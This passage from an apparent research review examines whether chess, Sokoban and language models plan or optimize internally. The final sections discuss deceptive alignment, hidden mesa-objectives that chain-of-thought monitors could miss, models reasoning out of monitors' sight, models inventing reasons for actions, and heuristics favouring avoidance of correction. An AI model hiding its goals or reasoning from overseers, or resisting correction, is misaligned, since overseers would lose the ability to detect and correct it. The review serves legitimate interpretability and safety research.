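*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still above that of probes on a random network.

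The results depended heavily on how the moves were arranged on the board. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured a piece on the square that piece had just moved to, as in the knight sacrifice. In three-move puzzles where all the moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. A different head mattered more in some longer puzzles that didn't end in checkmate.

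This dependence is a reason for caution, because Leela might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces calls for a knight sacrifice if a rook can reach h4. It would then need information from h4 without working through the moves in order. However, Cruz found that a given arrangement had similar effects whether it involved moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths, rather than having a separate pattern for each case. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

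To test whether Leela looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. The probability of each first move therefore depended partly on where that move led. Researchers haven't shown this for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

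This is still weaker than evidence of a comparison inside the network. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves raises the probability of the other. Leela could follow both lines separately and compare them only when it normalises the probabilities.

Jenner also told Filan about an informal test on puzzles where either of two first moves would start a winning sequence. Disrupting one move left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered it. This is consistent with the network representing that either move was enough, but the team tried the test on only a few puzzles and didn't publish it.

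### Correct moves that later layers reject

Leela can find the correct move by looking ahead but still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to read Leela's top-ranked move after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

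The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. Patching and blocking attention had effects similar to those in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, and only the final MLP displaced it.

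Leela's replacement moves tended to be safer. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent Leela chose a quiet move instead of a check, capture or other forcing move. Yet 97 percent of the time, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after Leela's choice.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this just before the final layer recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which supports their view that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. But on a general set of puzzles, the same steering also let Leela solve 34 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so some of the improvement probably came from making Leela favor such moves, not from restoring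 solutions it had already found.

Leela probably makes these mistakes because it learned to play safely, which works in most ordinary games, and does the same in unusual positions. The training objective doesn't explain them. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these positions, an average of 93 percent of the search effort went to the correct move, so Leela would have been trained towards the solution if the positions had come up in training.

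Evidence of an internal planner in a language model therefore wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour. Researchers would also need to know which other signals affect the model's output and when they override the plan.

### A recurrent network for Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

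The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning it receives rewards for solving levels but no model of how moves change the board. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's hidden state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 channels that each hold one number per square. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next, so the network can build a plan gradually and keep it.

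Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find the plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

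The probes read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, but they did far better than probes that read the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

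The researchers tried to change the agent's plan by using the probe's vector for each answer as a steering vector, which they added to the hidden state at chosen squares. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it normally avoided.

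| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. They also added the "never" vectors at every move, which made it hard for the agent to return to the short route. The test shows that the agent uses the plan and can plan around a route it represents as unavailable, but not how it chooses between two routes without intervention.

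### Time to think

If the agent refines its plan step by step, extra computation should improve the plan even when nothing on the board changes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five time steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these ticks, so the plan was moving closer to what the agent would eventually do. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point that its plans could be reliably decoded by the probes.

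Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. Without them, the agent was more likely to push a box too early and make the level impossible. The agent had also learned to gain time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every move carried a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles.

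The researchers could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. They also trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not perform explicit search. A later study of the same network found a path-selection mechanism that the probes had missed.

### Channels that hold paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's 96 channels one by one and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. They named these path channels. For example, a box-right channel is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store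 the second push until the first is finished.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous move but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41 percent. The path channels therefore store most of the information that the network needs for long plans.

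The researchers also found the rules for building a path in the network's weights. The network updates every square with the same kernels, which are small grids of weights that combine the values at a square and its neighbours. Some kernels extend a path by one square. If box-right is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it at the square to the left. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The kernels for straight paths have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

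### Two routes on a small board

On one board in the study, the agent can push a box to its target by either of two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The hidden state shows how the agent chooses between them.

In the first ticks, kernels that read the board activate the path channels next to the box and the target. The beginnings of both routes appear, and the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active at the box's square. The extension kernels then lengthen the routes from both ends. Targets and obstacles add negative values that stop the routes from running past them.

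The two directions also compete at the box's square, because each channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others. A simplified example with made-up weights shows why a small lead grows. Let $d$ be the activity for down and $r$ the activity for right, and suppose each update gives

$$d' = 1.5d - r, \qquad r' = 1.5r - d.$$

If $d$ starts at 1.0 and $r$ at 0.9, one update gives 0.60 and 0.35, and a second gives 0.55 and about −0.08, so down wins from a small initial lead. In the real network, box-down has a slightly stronger connection to itself, which breaks the tie. Box-down wins at the box's square by the agent's second time step, while the kernels are still extending other parts of the path. The route that starts with a push to the right then fades.

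The researchers confirmed this by removing the kernels that connect the box-down and box-right channels. Both routes then stayed active. The network could still generate two candidates but could no longer suppress one.

### Giving up a blocked path

The same kernels can remove a path that doesn't work. In a larger level, the agent was building a path backward from the target and reached a junction. The path continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The second wall produced a negative value in the path channel, which the extension kernels carried back along the path. The first choice at the junction weakened, the other direction replaced it, and the new path connected with the one growing from the box.

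When the researchers changed the negative value at the wall to a positive one, the agent kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They then made the same change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. This prevented the weakening in 85 percent of cases in long-term channels and 49 percent in short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels because they also use negative values in the competition between directions.

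This is closer to classical backtracking than anything researchers have traced in a language model, because the agent erases the failed path from its hidden state and continues from the junction. But it doesn't restore a stored copy of an earlier state.

### How the agent evaluates a path

Obstacles weaken a path and targets strengthen it, so a path's activity reflects whether it is likely to work. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to a value function, an estimate of how good an action is, and cite it when they argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. Their earlier value probe may have failed because it was designed to detect a separate estimate of each plan's value, whereas the network seems to express that value through the activity of the path itself.

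The network evaluates paths crudely, because its path channels don't represent length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per move and so scores higher with a shorter path. The agent usually picks the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target sooner. To separate length from timing, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer one, which arrived with higher activity because its last stretch was straight. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the agent chose the shorter one.

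The researchers used their account of the mechanism to repair a failure. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer walls, and it solved a 20 by 20 version of the level with the blocked path. It failed on a 40 by 40 version because the activity faded as the path grew. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the path stayed active for longer and the agent solved the level. They also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately.

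The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. The researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

### What the earlier probes had mixed together

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier probes, which gave weight to both the path channels and channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

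This made the probes less effective for changing behaviour. The table compares how often researchers changed the agent's action by editing the channels directly and by using the best probes from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Path channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53% | 21% |

The difference for boxes is within the margin of error. For the agent's own movement, the channels worked more than twice as well. Their score was still modest, partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

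The box result is the more worrying one for research on language models. The box probe passed the two tests researchers usually apply, predicting well and steering well, yet it mixed the plan with other information. This became clear only when the probe was checked against an independent account of the network. Most directions for backtracking, confidence or an upcoming answer in language models come from probes or differences of means, and no comparable account exists to check them against.

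### Candidates, extension, evaluation and selection

The Sokoban work traces four parts of a search. The table compares them with the evidence for Leela and for the rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Part | Sokoban agent | Leela | Haiku's couplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Several paths active at once | Two lines in selected puzzles | "Rabbit" and "habit" active together |
| Extension | Kernels lengthen paths from both ends | Heads carry information about later moves, but the full algorithm is unknown | The planned word shapes the line, but no sign of a draft line for each word |
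| Evaluation | Obstacles weaken a path and targets strengthen it | A later move affects the probability of the first | None found |
| Selection | Directions suppress one another | Output probabilities, which late layers can shift towards safe moves | One word controls the ending, but how it wins is unknown |

The gaps in the last column could reflect limits of the tools as well as of the model. The Sokoban agent has about 1.3 million parameters, applies the same rules at every square and stores each part of its plan at the matching place on the board. A language model has no such layout for an argument or a proof, and the steps it might plan don't come from a fixed list of four directions. Jenner suspects that planning in a language model would look quite different from what his team found in chess, so looking for an equivalent of path channels could miss it. It may be better to start with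 tasks where a language model has to choose between a few known routes and researchers can tell where each one leads.

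## Whether the findings show internal optimization

Taufeeque and colleagues call their Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer, and add that nobody has established whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal. The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper's definitions imply what researchers would have to find inside a reasoning model to call it a mesa-optimizer.

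### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training a neural network fits this description, because it searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the network's error. If training produces a network that also runs a search of its own, training is the base optimizer and the network is a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the measure training uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose between its own candidates. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, not to a smaller agent inside it.

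Their example of something that isn't an optimizer is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything when it labels a picture. The term "optimizer" describes a system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour, so good results, such as a reasoning model's high score in a mathematics competition, can't show that a system is an optimizer.

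The safety worry is that the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and would score equally well either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, an agent that had learned to head for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. Deceptive alignment is a particularly concerning form in which the network models the base objective well enough to pursue it, but pursues it only as a means to some other objective.

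### Optimization without an agent

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) found something like a mesa-optimizer in networks that only predict the next item in a sequence. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences of vectors. In the simplest kind, a single matrix turns each vector $s_t$ into the next one, $s_{t+1}$. To predict well, the transformer has to estimate the matrix from the vectors it has already received.

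The researchers hypothesised that it does this by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, but within the forward pass. The quantity it reduces would be the squared error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2, \qquad \Phi \leftarrow \Phi - \eta \nabla L_t(\Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the current estimate of the matrix, and $\eta$ is the step size. The estimate exists only in the activations, and the network's weights don't change.

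For example, suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, where each number is twice the one before, and $\Phi$ starts at 0 with $\eta = 0.1$. The first step raises $\Phi$ to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. With further steps, $\Phi$ approaches 2, which gives the correct prediction of 8 for the next number.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform one step of gradient descent if the vector at each position also contains the previous element of the sequence. Their transformers learned this arrangement during training. After the first attention layer, a linear probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that ordinary next-token training produced a gradient-based optimizer in a range of artificial tasks, and that the same mechanism let the networks learn new tasks from examples in the input.

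Taufeeque and colleagues object that this "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". The objective measures how well an estimate fits numbers the network has already received. The network doesn't choose actions for their consequences, so it doesn't pursue an outcome in the world, and the maze example has no obvious equivalent here.

It is also debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly, because the weights only have to carry out the update and the squared error need not appear in the activations. Still, gradient descent is a standard case of optimization, and it would be odd to exclude it just because it happens inside a network. The result is good evidence that next-token training can produce internal optimization, but it provides very little evidence about goals.

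### The claim about the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The agent chooses actions and builds several paths before it moves. Its learned kernels also encode part of a model of its world, placing activity on the square that a push would reach and negative values where a push is impossible. The agent then favours the path with the higher activity, which acts as a rough estimate of value.

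This estimate differs from the reward used in training, because it ignores the length of a path. The researchers consider the difference benign.

The claim of internal optimization seems reasonable. The same activity serves as both the plan and its score, so a strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues might object that the agent has no explicit objective. But their definition doesn't require a separate component for the score, and changing the negative value at a wall changed which path the agent kept.

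But the agent is a narrow optimizer. Its candidates are routes across a grid, and its criterion depends on walls and targets, so it couldn't use either outside Sokoban. The agent shows that training by reward can produce an agentic mesa-optimizer, but not how often this happens in larger networks with more varied training.

### What the argument would need

To establish that a reasoning model is a mesa-optimizer with a goal of its own, researchers would need evidence for five premises:

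1. The network represents outcomes that lie ahead, such as a later word, an answer or the result of a step.
2. These representations cause its output.
3. It compares several candidates.
4. It scores the candidates by a criterion, and the scores decide which one it uses.
5. It applies the same criterion across different tasks.

A network can satisfy the premises about representation and cause without searching, as in the example of the planned "accountant". To be an optimizer, it would also have to compare candidates and score them. The definition doesn't require the same criterion across tasks, so a network that ranked rhymes by one rule and proof steps by another would be optimizing in both cases. But it would have many small objectives and no general goal, and the worry about hidden goals is mainly about general ones.

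The table compares the cases. "No evidence" means that the experiments didn't find it, often because they didn't look for it.

| Case | Represents a later outcome | Affects the output | Several candidates | Scores them | Same criterion across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rhyme, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| "An" before "accountant", Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
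| Rhyme at the newline, Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Later tokens in code, Gemma-2-2B | In some programs | Yes | In one program | No evidence | No evidence |
| Backtracking vectors, R1 distills | Unclear | Yes | No evidence | Perhaps a sign of doubt | Steering works on mixed tasks |
| Confidence direction, 32B reasoning models | Concerns an answer already written | Yes | Usually one | One answer at a time | Mathematics and multiple choice |
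| Influential sentences, 14B R1 distill | In the text | Yes, through the text | Across repeated samples | No evidence | No evidence |
| Early tool decision, Qwen3-4B | Yes | Yes, with continuous steering | Two options | No evidence | No evidence |
| Early answers, R1 | Yes | Not shown | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Passing guesses, GPT-OSS 20B | Current best answer | Yes, through the text | Yes, in turn | No evidence | No evidence |
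| Continuous thoughts, fine-tuned GPT-2 | Final answer | Hardly, on logic puzzles | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Continuous thoughts, small model trained from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes, in parallel | Uneven weights, cause unclear | One task |
| Changing answers, Huginn | Yes | Yes | Yes, in turn | Gradual settling also fits | No evidence |
| Look-ahead, Leela | Yes | Yes | Two lines in some puzzles | In part | Chess only |
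| Paths, Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, crudely | Sokoban only |
| In-context regression, small transformers | Next element only | Yes | One estimate, refined | Yes, by squared error | Several kinds of sequence |

All five premises have to hold in the same network. The plan was found in Haiku, the confidence direction in Olmo and the competing paths in a Sokoban network, so these findings don't show that a reasoning model has all three.

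### Where the evidence runs out

Most of the language models studied represent something that comes later in the text, and in most cases that representation affects the output. Evidence that they represent several candidates is less consistent, although doing so may be common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that language models retain information about correct continuations that they don't use. But a model could retain an alternative without comparing it with the one it writes.

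There is almost no evidence of scoring. The features that Hanna and Ameisen found for planned words appear to represent the word in general, not the word as a plan. They found nothing that marks "accountant" as a goal or measures a sentence's progress towards it.

The confidence direction comes closest to a general criterion because it influenced whether models kept checking in both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But it seems to apply to one answer at a time, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether models use it to choose between answers.

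The tools make a shared criterion hard to find. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, Lindsey and colleagues' explanations of Haiku each apply only to one prompt, whereas an account of the Sokoban agent's weights applies to every board. An attribution graph for one couplet can't show whether the same component would evaluate a proof. Failing to find scoring is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. For example, an earlier probe failed to detect the Sokoban agent's scoring.

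### Three readings of a reasoning model

The findings could mean that a reasoning model runs an optimizer within its forward pass. The transformer architecture allows this, since small transformers can run gradient descent in a few layers and the chess network Leela looks several moves ahead in 15 layers. No experiment has found such a process in a reasoning language model. To find one, researchers would need to identify an activation that tracks how well each candidate would turn out, raise it for a losing candidate and see the model switch to that candidate. They would then need to repeat the test with the same activation on a different kind of task.

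Another interpretation is that the search happens in the written text. Suppose a user asks for three primes that add up to 100. The model might write "2, 5 and 93", then write that 93 is divisible by 3, and try "2, 19 and 79". The text holds the candidates and the results of the checks, so each forward pass only has to continue it sensibly. The network and its text together perform a search, although the network alone may not. The user's question supplies the criterion, so the search doesn't require the model to have an objective of its own.

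This description fits some stretches of reasoning well. The models that Scalena and colleagues cut off partway went through several guesses before settling on an answer, and the outcome of the hexadecimal problem depended on a choice between methods. The description fits less well after a model proposes its first answer, because the model then usually rechecks that answer and rarely produces a second. The text may also omit what drives the choice. When researchers steered a model towards calling a tool, it made up reasons for the call.

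The remaining interpretation is that reasoning consists of many learned heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) explains arithmetic in language models this way. It describes neurons that respond when the result lies in a certain range or fits a certain digit pattern, and that promote matching answers. For 47 + 36, for example, one group of neurons might favour numbers in the eighties and another numbers ending in 3. Together they would produce 83, although neither group adds the two numbers.

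Backtracking could work the same way. One heuristic might produce "Wait" after a surprising result, another might recheck the last calculation, and a third might end the reasoning when confidence is high. Some training results support this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks learned to follow a path by looking up the next connection, but never learned to find which path led to the goal.

Heuristics and search are hard to separate because a search can be built from simple rules. The kernels in the Sokoban agent are very simple rules, such as extending a path by one square. They amount to a search because the network applies them repeatedly to several paths and uses the results to choose between them. Finding simple rules inside a language model therefore doesn't rule out search. Researchers also have to find out whether the rules respond to a candidate's consequences or only to its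 surface features.

Unfamiliar problems could help distinguish heuristics from search. A heuristic should fail when its usual cue is misleading, while a search should still succeed if it can work out the consequences. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. Plants rely on heuristics produced by natural selection, but human brains also optimize, which lets people do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

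In the models studied so far, search written out in the reasoning text, combined with learned heuristics, explains more of the evidence than an optimizer inside the forward pass does. Short-range planning, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme word before writing the line, is compatible with all three explanations.

### What "new" could mean

If reasoning models did optimize internally, whether that was new would depend on the comparison.

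Reasoning models show little sign of a new kind of process compared with their base models. Reasoning training often seems to reuse what the base model already has, although distillation may add more. Nobody has found a mechanism for scoring candidates in either kind of model, so no experiment has compared one before and after reasoning training. Von Oswald and colleagues found that next-token training can produce an internal optimizer in small transformers. If the same is true of language models, they could acquire one in pretraining, before any reasoning training.

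Internal optimization would go beyond written search if the network did something the text doesn't, such as following several branches at once in a single vector. Written reasoning has to follow them one after another. So far, the best evidence for parallel search comes from small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles, not from fine-tuned language models.

Researchers have so far found less evidence of internal optimization in reasoning models than in game-playing networks. A language model would go beyond those networks if it applied the same criterion to problems as different as a proof and a travel plan. Finding such a criterion would be the most important discovery for safety, but the premise that one exists has the least evidence.

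### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the reasoning models were distilled models, and Haiku dates from 2024. These results are therefore weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

Planning improved with size within the Qwen-3 family, so frontier models could plan much further ahead. But size predicted planning poorly across model families, and the edit that changed Haiku's planned rhyme worked less well in Claude Opus 4.6. Frontier models might plan more while their plans become harder to locate.

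The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an estimate that GPT-6 Astra can do this for mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes.

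Many of the results from small models depend on how little those models can do in one forward pass. For instance, Xu and colleagues found that their models had to count in writing, which a stronger model might not need to do. However, if a model solves a problem without writing out its steps, that doesn't show that it searched for the answer. It might have compared several approaches, but it might also have applied a very large stock of heuristics or recalled a similar problem.

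Differences in architecture weaken the inference further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. If the report is correct, Huginn may be a better guide to GPT-6 Astra than the R1 distills are. Repeated layers would give a model more opportunity to revise an answer before writing anything, though not necessarily by searching.

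### Hidden goals and written reasoning

If a reasoning model contains an optimizer in its forward pass, its mesa-objective could differ from what training rewarded, and the difference might appear only in unfamiliar situations. Its chain of thought could describe the steps accurately but omit the comparison used to choose between them, so monitors that read only the text would miss it. Researchers would have to look for the objective in the activations. Other learned preferences could still override it, as Sandmann and colleagues found with Leela's look-ahead.

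If the search takes place in the text, the chain of thought is much more useful for oversight, because a model that needs to write down its candidates and checks can't easily pursue a complicated hidden plan without leaving traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reading these traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety, fragile partly because developers could move the reasoning into hidden vectors. The experts interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report, disagreed about whether such designs will replace reasoning in text.

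Even search that a model writes out can be misleading, because an influence such as the hint in Macar and colleagues' experiments may not show in any single sentence. Comparing many rollouts with and without the suspected influence is a better way to detect it than reading one rollout closely.

If reasoning is mostly a collection of heuristics, there may be no single hidden goal to find. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. A model built from heuristics could appear to pursue a clear goal on familiar tasks but behave incoherently on others. Its written doubts would also be less informative, because it might write "Wait" out of habit without having detected an error.

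The absence of an optimizer wouldn't make such a model safe. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that a system may not need search to have one. Heuristics that all favoured the same result, such as gaining approval or avoiding correction, could consistently produce behaviour that favours that result, even if no component of the model represented the result as a goal. Researchers would be more likely to notice this by testing the model in many unusual situations than by looking for an objective inside it.
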